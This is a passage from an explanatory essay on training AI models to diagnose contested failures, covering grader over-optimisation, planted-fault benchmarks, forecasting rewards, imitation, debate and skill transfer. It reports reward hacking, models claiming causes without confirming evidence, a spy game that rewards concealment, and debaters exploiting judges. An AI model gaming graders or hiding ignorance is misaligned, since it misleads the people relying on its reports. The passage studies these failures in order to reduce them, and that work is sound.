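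Developers can also stop training early. The models in the studies by Yang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues peaked before training ended, so stopping at the peak would have kept the gain. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve quality at a given distance from that starting point.

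How much training against a grader is worthwhile depends on how much the grader has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further training can't reliably add to the gain. More data raises this limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which increases the possible gain by only about 41%.

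Another remedy is to refresh the grader with new human judgements of the model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this *k* times adds β*d* log *k* to the true score. The calculation relies on the untested assumption that each refresh restarts the curve with the same constants, and they say that it must break down at some point. Refreshing the grader also doesn't fix random errors.

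Yang and colleagues tested a less resource-intensive way to vary the grader. At each training step they ignored a random subset of the rubric's criteria, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. With about half of the criteria left out, the average score from the stronger judge late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

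Combining several graders works well if they make different mistakes. In the example with 100 reports, averaging four graders with independent errors would raise the winning report's true quality from 1.8 to 2.2. If the graders shared half of their error variance, the figure would be about 2.0, and adding more graders could not raise it above 2.05. AI judges trained on similar text probably share many errors, including a tendency to overrate confident prose. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that the way a developer combines rewards can itself cause unwanted behaviour. For instance, if a readability score is easier to raise than an accuracy score, a model trained on their sum may improve mostly in readability.

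The evidence doesn't support premise 6 as a general law. Training against an imperfect grader usually brings real improvement at first, and the size of the later decline depends on the grader, the rubric and the length of training. A developer could therefore use a strong judge to teach a model to get a project's timeline right and cite the project's records, and stop training before the gains reverse.

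It is harder to know when to stop training a model if it is graded on saying which cause mattered most. Every experiment here detected the decline by comparing the training grades with something better, such as a known answer or a stronger panel. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the model's own probabilities that needs no panel. They compared how likely the model was to write the same answers with and without access to the rubric, and this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. But they could trust the signal only because they had a panel to compare it with. The lawyer and the engineer in the billing project would have to agree on such a panel before either could tell that a model was getting worse.

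## Training diagnosis without an agreed answer: planted faults, forecasts, expert examples and debate

If the lawyer and the engineer can't agree on a panel, the developer may still be able to change the task so that nobody has to grade a contested conclusion. The developer could cause the failure deliberately and so know the answer, or hold back a fact and reward the diagnosis that best predicts it. The developer could also skip scoring and train the model to imitate an expert, or have two models argue for rival diagnoses so that a judge can spot weak arguments more easily.

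### Breaking a system on purpose

Engineers who deliberately break a working system know what is wrong with it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build the 754 test cases in *Cloud-OpsBench*, which cover 57 kinds of fault. They worked with two demonstration websites, a shop made up of 11 small services and a train-booking site made up of 41. For each case, an automated system restored the website to a clean state, confirmed that it worked, introduced one fault and checked that the expected symptoms appeared. The last check matters because cloud software often recovers by itself. The researchers discarded 46 of the 800 planned faults because they never produced stable or diagnosable symptoms.

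They then recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned for each broken website. A model under test queries the recording instead of the live site, so every model investigates the same failure and developers can restart the investigation as often as they like. An answer counts as correct only if it names both the faulty component and the kind of fault. The highest scores among eleven models were 78% on the shop and 68% on the booking site. Most of the eleven date from 2025, so newer models would probably score higher.

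The researchers also listed the facts an investigator would need to confirm each cause, allowing for different ways to reach the same conclusion. GPT-5 often stopped investigating before it had gathered those facts.

| GPT-5's investigations | Shop | Booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Right cause, complete evidence | about 35% | about 39% |
| Right cause, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 29.4% |
| Wrong cause, complete evidence | 3.9% | 1.5% |
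| Wrong cause, incomplete evidence | about 28% | about 30% |

Almost half of GPT-5's correct answers on the shop, and more than two fifths on the booking site, therefore lacked part of the evidence. The researchers read 100 investigations of this kind by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73 of them the model had stopped at an error message without tracing its source, in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence, and in the other five it had confirmed the cause by a valid route that the researchers hadn't listed. In a separate example, a model correctly blamed a slow page on a delay in the code, which contained a three-second pause, but it hadn't opened the code.

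*Cloud-OpsBench* is a test, but a developer could train a model on similar cases. Rewarding only the final answer would reinforce lucky guesses as well as careful investigations. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a stricter filter that keeps an investigation for training only if it names the right cause and has collected enough of the evidence that distinguishes that cause from its rivals. A developer could also penalise bad reasoning directly. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes of six openly available models into 16 kinds, such as blaming the component that merely reports a symptom or settling on the first hypothesis. People make the first mistake too, for example when a city blames its help desk for a failure because the complaints arrive there.

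### What a model learned from planted causes

In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) trained a model to find planted causes in simulated advertising campaigns. For each case, their simulator picks either no cause or one of eleven, such as a product going out of stock. It then generates the figures that would follow, mixed with ordinary noise and misleading seasonal changes. The model searches these figures and must name the cause. For some causes, it must also identify exactly which part of the campaign's audience or advertising space the problem affected.

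The model was first trained to imitate 1,200 investigations in which Claude Opus 4.8 had reached the right answer. It was then trained on about 4,500 cases, with a reward that depended almost entirely on whether its diagnosis matched the planted cause.

| Model | All 235 test cases | The 20 cases with no cause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B before training | 15.9% | 41% |
| After imitation | 63.7% | 76% |
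| After imitation and reward training | 75.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5, without this training | 68.6% | 87% |

A fairly small model thus overtook Claude Opus 5 at one kind of diagnosis. But reward training also made it worse at recognising when nothing had gone wrong, and it named a cause in about half of those cases. The sample is small, although the model attempted each case five times. The reward may explain the decline, because it penalised naming a false cause no more than missing a real one. A model unsure whether anything was wrong would therefore score better by naming a cause whenever that cause was more likely than no cause. A larger penalty for naming false causes might correct this. Without one, the model could learn the habit Cook criticised of always finding a root cause.

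Sun and colleagues also kept only cases in which the planted cause stood out clearly in the figures. The records of a failed project may not contain enough evidence to identify a cause. A model trained only on solvable cases may never learn to report that the evidence is too thin.

### Planting a management mistake

Each case in *Cloud-OpsBench* has a single, technical fault. The billing project's causes were organisational, and they acted together. A developer would have to simulate an organisation to plant causes like these.

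Parts of such a simulation already exist. In *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), an ordinary program decides what happens in an imaginary company and records it, while language models write only the resulting emails and documents. *SynthCorp* (2026) simulates a business's data and logs every operation that changes it. Both can therefore produce messy documents along with a reliable account of the events behind them. A developer could add a late change to the requirements and check whether a model finds it.

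It is much harder to make the consequences realistic. When Wang, Yu and colleagues broke the shop, real software determined what happened next. In a simulated company, a developer has to decide what a late change does. If the developer writes the billing rule into the simulator, the model will learn that fixed dates are dangerous. If another developer writes a rule in which only testing matters, a second model will learn to blame testing. The lawyer and the engineer would then argue about the simulator instead of the rubric.

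The developer can reduce this problem by giving each simulated project a different rule. A fixed belief about deadlines would then earn no reward on average, and the model would have to use the documents to work out which events mattered in each project. This would train it to read evidence, even if none of the rules matched a real city.

In a more ambitious version, teams of AI agents would write actual billing software, some with a fixed date, some with late changes and some with little time to test. Whether the launch failed would then depend on how well the software worked. The developer could also rerun the same project with one condition changed, which the city can never do. Comparing projects under different conditions would take the city decades, but with AI teams the main limit would be the cost of computing.

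AI teams may fail for different reasons than human teams, though. Agents with no careers to protect might share bad news freely, so a model trained on their failures would get little practice at noticing when people had withheld it. A simulation also wouldn't settle which measure of blame to use, even once the rule is known.

### Hiding part of the record

A developer can also plant a fact in the task and leave the conclusion open. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts a party game in which players try to identify a spy. Five copies of a model do the same work, such as summarising a government report. Four read the whole report, and the spy reads a version with a fifth of the text missing. All five then read the summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote. The program has a record of which copy was the spy, so it can check the votes automatically. Voters earn a reward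 for identifying the spy, and writers lose reward when their summaries attract votes.

The researchers expected writers to produce better work to avoid suspicion, and this seems to have happened. Over 100 games each of summarising and story-writing, outputs that attracted more votes also ranked lower when GPT-4o judged their quality. In a blind comparison, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. The trained model's stories were about as good as those of a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores, which cost about $900 to generate.

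For the billing project, four copies could read the full record and the fifth a version without the change requests. A report that left out the late changes, or described them vaguely, would attract votes. The game would reward thorough use of the evidence, and nobody would need to decide in advance which cause mattered most.

It would also reward hiding ignorance and conforming to the majority, neither of which the city wants. The spy gains by hiding what it doesn't know, and the researchers write that they want outputs that are "both higher-quality and more deceptive". Deception does little harm in a story, but a diagnostic model should admit that it hasn't seen the change requests. Voters with the full record can catch an invented detail more easily than a sentence vague enough to fit any record. Voters are also looking for the odd one out. If four reports attribute the failure to the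 late changes and one fully informed report attributes it to the fixed date, voters may take the dissenter for the spy. Training would then discourage minority diagnoses whatever their merits. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested summaries, stories and mathematics, so their results don't show how serious either problem would be in diagnosis.

### Scoring forecasts honestly

A forecast can be scored without a judge once the facts are in. The usual penalty for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

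penalty = (probability given − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of collapse. A model that reports 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.30, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25. Reporting the probability that the evidence supports always gives the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call scores with this property proper scoring rules.

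Several groups have trained language models this way. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from a prediction market. The model searched the news available on several dates before each event and gave probabilities each time. All the events happened after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the results. Training reduced its average penalty on new events from 0.731 to 0.626, measured with a version of the score for questions with several possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the model before training.

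To get this result, Ye and colleagues had to change the advantage formula so that it subtracted the group's mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives some outcomes more influence than others, so reporting the honest probability may no longer bring the highest reward.

Other groups report similar gains. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that forecast better than four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) cut their model's penalty by 27%, and it beat a model with seven times as many parameters.

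### A forecast from the billing project

The developer could turn a diagnosis into a forecast by withholding part of the record. Suppose one model diagnoses the billing failure from everything except the engineers' post-launch list of defects. A second model reads only the diagnosis and estimates the chance that most of the failed bills passed through code written for the late changes. The first model's reward depends on the second model's penalty for error in that estimate.

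The second model might predict 80% from a report that attributes the failure to the late changes, and 40% from one that attributes it to thin testing. If the list shows that most of the failed bills did pass through the late code, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.36, and training favours the first report without anyone having to judge which diagnosis was better.

But the list doesn't show that late changes mattered more than thin testing, because full testing might have caught all of those defects. The first report earned its reward by locating the errors, which is useful but doesn't establish what would have prevented them.

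A model's forecasts can all be correct without establishing what caused a failure. Suppose late changes used up the time for testing in all the city's past projects with fixed dates, so late changes and thin testing always occurred together. One model attributes collapse to thin testing and another attributes it to late changes. Their forecasts are identical and always right, so each has a penalty of 0. The city then guarantees full testing on its next project but still allows late changes. The first model now forecasts success and the second forecasts collapse. The system collapses under the billing rule, and the first model gets its first penalty.

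To learn about causes, then, the model needs rewards for forecasting the effects of deliberate changes. One such change doesn't reveal the whole rule. The second model still hasn't learned that thin testing would also have been enough to cause the failure, and would learn this only if the city banned late changes and cut the testing anyway. Results from whole projects arrive slowly and depend on luck, but rerunning the software without the late code would give some results within hours.

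Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding forecasts against a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise that outcome. A model that predicted the collapse for a bad reason would get the same reward as one that predicted it for a good reason, much as GPT-5 got credit for causes it hadn't confirmed.

### Experts who cannot state their rules

People who are good at diagnosis often can't explain how they do it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". He noted that we can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how we recognise it. If diagnosis depends on this kind of knowledge, a rubric will omit some of it however carefully experts write it. A model might still learn the skill from examples of what experts do.

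Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) describes an attempt at this in the media company's own newsroom. Dan Shipper wanted an AI copy editor that would catch the same sentence-level problems as Kate Lee, Every's editor in chief. He first gave general-purpose models prompts and style guides. These conveyed the rules Lee could put into words, but not how she chose between rules that conflicted, and adding instructions only made the list of exceptions longer. For example, a repeated word can be lazy in one paragraph and essential to the rhythm of another.

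Shipper then trained several models on 30,027 of Lee's past suggestions. To test a model, he gives it the original versions of sentences she has edited and compares its edits with hers. He will count the project a success if the model catches nine in ten of the edits Lee would make, she accepts nine in ten of its suggestions as written, and it never introduces a serious error. The article doesn't report any results, so it is better evidence that written rules fell short than that imitation works.

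Diagnosis offers far fewer examples than copy editing. No manager sees enough large projects to supply 30,000 diagnoses, though a large company might have thousands of reports on small outages. A copy editor's changes are also short and appear next to the sentences they correct, whereas a diagnosis may depend on a conversation that nobody wrote down. A model that sees only the final report may learn to copy its style.

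Imitation also copies the expert's mistakes. A model trained on reports like GAO's review of HealthCare.gov would learn to recommend better contract management and, like GAO, might make no recommendation about launch dates. Imitation doesn't settle disputes between experts either. If half the examples came from the lawyer and half from the engineer, the model might blame the late changes in one report and the fixed date in the next. The developer could label each example with its author and purpose, so the city could ask for either kind of analysis.

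When the answer is known, the developer can remove some of these mistakes. Sun and colleagues kept only the investigations by Claude Opus 4.8 that had found the planted cause, and later reward training raised the score further. A contested diagnosis has no known answer to filter by, so the developer has to trust the expert.

### Learning from the model's own experience

On-policy self-distillation replaces the human expert with a better-informed copy of the model. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes how it could help models learn at work. Suppose a model spends a week on the billing project, reading the records and talking to the engineers. By the end, it has all of this in its context, the text it can refer to while working, but its parameters haven't changed, so a new session would start without any of it.

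The training uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that has the week's context and a student that doesn't. As the student attempts a task, the developer compares its probabilities for each next word with the teacher's, and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If the student gives "testing" the highest probability in a sentence about causes and the teacher gives "deadline" the highest, training makes the student more likely to write "deadline". The student gets a correction at every word instead of one score at the end, and the method needs no outside reward.

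This feedback becomes less useful once the student has made a mistake, because everything it writes afterwards follows from an error the teacher would have avoided. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from that point. More basically, the student can learn only from the teacher's answers. If the week's conversations were mostly with engineers who blamed the city, those answers may reflect the same opinion, and training would make it permanent. Patel imagines a user deciding at the end of the week, with a thumbs up or down, whether the model should keep what it learned. That would bring back a human grader, who might be the lawyer or the engineer.

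### Two models and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by debate. Two equally capable models defend different answers to a question, a person or a weaker model decides which is right, and the winner gets the reward. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when an opponent points it out. If one model wrote that the billing team had tested for ten weeks, the other could cite the schedule, which shows three.

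*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early debate experiments and reports mixed results. Debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge already had all the information, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. A judge in the billing dispute would probably be between these two cases, with access to the records but no time to read them all.

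Carro and colleagues ran their own tests with 507 people, using questions about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Each question had one true and one false answer, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups of people using weighted voting reached 65.3%.

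AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer. A developer who trained a model on a weak AI judge's verdicts could therefore reward the worse argument quite often.

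In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged the answer. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The other two showed no benefit.

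In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

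Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues cite two studies of this. In one, debate raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary feedback from an AI judge.

### When the better-supported diagnosis should win

These experiments suggest that a debate should favour the better-supported side when the weaker case depends on a false or unsupported claim, the opponent can find that claim, and the judge can and does check it.

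Some disputes about the billing project meet these conditions. If one model argued that full testing alone would have saved the launch, its opponent could reply that the fixed date and the late changes were enough to cause the collapse. Engineers could partly check which model was right by fixing the defects that testing would have found and rerunning the system.

The lawyer's and the engineer's diagnoses don't meet these conditions. The lawyer and the engineer compare the project with different sets of other projects, and neither comparison contains an error that an opponent could expose. Two models could defend these diagnoses without either saying anything false. The judge would then have to choose based on the purpose of the diagnosis, habit or which model wrote better, and training would reward whatever decided the choice. Telling the judge the purpose beforehand would help, as it did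 with votes and rubrics.

The developer could instead ask the critic to challenge the individual claims in a report, but not its main conclusion. This resembles the single critique that worked for Elasky and colleagues, and it would teach a model to write reports that withstand informed criticism. The lawyer's report and the engineer's could both pass, and the reward would then favour neither.

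## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to judgement

Planted faults, forecasts and debates all give a model some practice at diagnosis. A simpler plan is to train it only on tasks with known answers, such as repairing bugs and solving contest problems, and hope that it also gets better at diagnosis. Premise 7 is that too little skill carries over for this to work. Amodei told Patel that he already sees a good deal of skill carrying over. Others who build or study these systems are less sure, and some of the disagreement comes from people making different claims.

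### Worse, slower or stuck

"AI is weak at judgement" can mean that today's models do worse on judgement tasks than on mathematics and code, that they are improving more slowly on judgement tasks, or that they will stop improving before they get good. Only the last would keep models from ever giving a good explanation of a failure like the billing project's.

*When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that large gaps remain when Anthropic's Claude models have to choose their own goals. Anthropic accepts that models are worse at judgement than at checkable tasks, but disputes that their judgement is improving more slowly. Every ability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but accepts that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement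 that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that sceptics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. In his view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and some skill carries over from tasks that are easier to check. He accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

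Toby Ord thinks skill from checkable tasks does carry over to judgement, but that the resulting gains are notably smaller than those on checkable tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, so they aren't predicting that its judgement will stop improving.

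### A constant lag and a growing gap

Todd's claim of a constant lag and the claim of a growing chasm can both be true. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, counted in the time they would take a person. For leading models, that length has recently doubled about every four months. Suppose a model can now do checkable tasks that take a person 64 hours, but only judgement tasks that take a person one hour.

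| | Checkable tasks, doubling every 4 months | Judgement tasks, doubling every 4 months | Judgement tasks, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 64 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| In a year | 512 hours | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Lag behind checkable tasks in a year | – | 24 months | 30 months |

If both abilities double at the same rate, judgement stays two years behind, but the difference between them grows from 63 hours to 504. Todd could call this a constant lag and a critic could call it a growing gap, and both would be right. Their disagreement is factual only if judgement doubles more slowly, as in the last column, where the lag in years also grows.

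Even reliable measurements of how models' judgement improves over time wouldn't show what caused the improvement. A company can train its models directly on judgement tasks, using rubrics and reward models, and their scores will rise whether or not any skill carried over from mathematics. To isolate transfer, researchers have to train a model only on checkable tasks and then test it on judgement tasks.

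### A controlled comparison

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with about four billion parameters. The model had learned to predict text but had no further training as an assistant. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts with the same learning method, and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies earned reward when their final answer matched a known answer. For the others, a reward model scored the whole response without seeing a known answer.

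They then tested each copy on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended requests. A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared each response with one from a reference model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the copy won, adjusted for response length. The untrained model scored 4.3.

| Training prompts | Reward for matching a known answer | Reward from a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
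| Questions from many subjects, mostly scientific | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation | – | 54.0 |
| Conversation only | – | 61.2 |

Yin and colleagues found that when models were trained with checked answers, the quality of their open-ended responses stayed fairly low whatever the prompts, but when they were trained with a reward model, it rose as the prompts became more open-ended. They emphasise how far the scores from checked answers fell below even the lowest score from a reward model.

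The same figures also show a lot of transfer. Training on conversation added 56.9 points, while training only on checked mathematics added 25.6, or 45% as much. Training on checked questions from many subjects added 54% as much. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, mathematics produced 71% of the gain from conversation training, and the mixed subjects produced 74%. "Real but notably smaller" is a fair description of these gains. Some of the improvement may be less impressive than it looks, because a model that has only learned to continue text can improve a great deal just by learning to answer the question.

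More checkable practice doesn't seem to close the rest of the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. This is the study's best evidence that there is a limit to what transfer alone can do.

Skill carried over easily between checkable subjects. The mathematics prompts contained almost no programming, but training on them raised the model's score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%. Skill also carried over from conversation to mathematics. The copy trained only on conversation scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on checked mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already reflect something about correct reasoning.

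The imbalance probably arises because a check on the final answer gives a clear explanation and a muddled one the same score, so training can't favour the clear one. Such a check couldn't score most of what the city cares about in a report on the billing project, such as which causes the report emphasises and whether it is fair to the other side.

An AI judge supplied all the open-ended scores, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. If both score thorough, friendly answers highly, training on the reward model will raise a model's scores from the judge even if its judgement doesn't improve. Length and formatting don't explain the gap. After Arena-Hard's correction for both, the conversation-trained copy still won 77.0% of comparisons and the mathematics-trained copy 62.8%. The pattern also held for other reward models and for two other small models, one of them twice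 the size. Leading models are far larger and may carry over more or less of what they learn.

The study measures whether chat responses are pleasing and helpful, which is far from contested judgement, as people don't argue about chat answers the way they argue about failed projects. Still, the fairly clear practical lesson is that a developer who wants good diagnoses would probably do better to train on diagnoses with an imperfect grader than to rely on skill carrying over from mathematics. The developer would then have to deal with the problems such graders cause.

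### What Anthropic's curve measures

Anthropic's evidence comes from much stronger models doing real work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, Claude had to find out why a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave it little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

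Claude had found a but-for cause by changing one thing and running the system again, which is the best method for finding one. The task was open-ended because nobody had said where to look, but anyone could check the answer. "Open-ended" in Anthropic's sense therefore covers many tasks with a definite solution, and a rising success rate on them is little evidence of skill at tasks without one. A Claude model also classified which sessions had succeeded, counting those where the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so a session could be counted as a success because the user hadn't noticed a mistake.

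A second measure comes closer to judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored badly on a test, took a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The company's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 won 64%.

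The main weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it chose moments when the person was known to have gone wrong. The result can therefore show that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they choose better than people. The judge also knew how each session had ended. Students in Baron and Hershey's study rated the same decision higher when it turned out well, and an AI judge that knows the ending may likewise reward the step that happened to lead there over the step that made most sense at the time. The investigation ends in a finding, so the test mostly measures whether a model can anticipate that finding, whereas a failed project may never yield one that everyone accepts.

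### METR's harder tasks

METR updated its time-horizon measure in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. They found that these abilities are improving rapidly and, in the words of the paper's full title, "getting harder to measure".

The update includes longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones, two of which depend heavily on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models marked philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the models marked arguments less well than people did and that METR's staff found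 none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The two reports about test design are hard to reconcile unless a test could meet the bar without being useful to METR's staff. Either way, models were improving at designing tests but were not yet good at it.

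Designing a test is in some ways like writing a lesson from a failed project, because nobody can look up the right answer and the designer has to guess what will matter later. But the people who scored the designs all worked for one organisation and wanted the tests for the same purpose. The lawyer and the engineer don't share a purpose, so even an excellent score on this task wouldn't show that a model could satisfy both. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

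According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that a general index of AI ability would predict for the same models. He puts the difference at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the leading model of September 2026, the index implies tasks of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would suggest.

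If he is right, the gap is really growing, and is not just a constant lag described differently. But his benchmark figure is an extrapolation, and he lists readers' objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Real work also differs from a benchmark in many ways besides being hard to check. An employee's request may depend on a conversation the model wasn't given or a system it can't access, so a model could fail at the request despite having good judgement about the information it has.

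A single property of tasks may not explain the whole pattern. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's records of models at work to test several explanations for why AI agents are so much stronger on some tasks than on others, and found little or no support for any of them. The author mostly attributes this to the method and the data, but came to doubt that simple, measurable properties of tasks can describe the difference. It is still plausible that models are good at whatever is easy to check, but the evidence comes more from examples than from a statistical test.

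### Marking philosophical arguments

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has built a benchmark called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) for reasoning that no experiment can settle. It contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models each score the arguments, and a model does well if its scores are close to the experts'. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other benchmarks to help find out whether AI systems could help people plan for risks where there is no practical feedback to learn from, which is also the city's situation after the collapse. METR (2026) included LMCA among the few tests it ran itself on Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

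Todd reports steady, rapid improvement on LMCA over three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. This projection fits his estimate of a couple of years' lag, but it assumes that the remaining improvement will be no harder than the improvement so far. He mentions similar progress on another Redwood test, in which people grade models' comments on research notes.

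LMCA comes closest of these benchmarks to contested judgement, because its arguments concern questions on which philosophers have disagreed for decades. It measures whether a model recognises a good argument as these experts do. This doesn't require the model to resolve the questions, since someone can think an argument is strong while rejecting its conclusion. But a model can match the experts' scores by learning their tastes, including any they wouldn't defend.

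A model that could judge arguments well would be useful to the city because it would detect when a report's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. But it could also rate the lawyer's case for stable requirements and the engineer's case for a flexible date as about equally strong, and the city would then need some other basis for choosing which advice to follow.

Todd also cites evidence that models are improving at work considered hard to check. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a demanding benchmark of legal work, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled during the year. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-written text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Spending and preferences are some evidence of quality, but weaker evidence for diagnosis than for fiction, because pleasing readers is much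 of a novel's purpose, while a report can convince the city council and still name the wrong cause.

### Research taste with the problem already chosen

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which problems are worth working on, which experiments to run and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) sets the problem in advance and measures the other two. On eight AI research tasks, the model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. A model that reaches an expert's score with half as much computing is counted as having twice the taste.

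Sherburn recruited 24 experts and took the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half as much computing, a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average expert attempt. With only eight tasks, the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is slightly better than the experts. The claim that models are worse than people at judgement is therefore false for this kind of judgement.

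Sherburn's two measures give different rates of improvement in taste. The computing multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But their final scores on the same tasks have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One possible explanation is that extra computing adds little near the end of an attempt, so a model with a slightly better final score passes the expert's score much sooner. A reader could cite the multiplier to argue that taste is following the same curve as coding, or the final scores to argue that it lags.

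TasteVal is a checkable stand-in for judgement. Each experiment returns a number, and the model can try again with a different design. Improving a design this way takes skill, and an investigator needs some of the same skill to decide which fault to test for first. But the city can't repeat its launch to see which changes improve the result.

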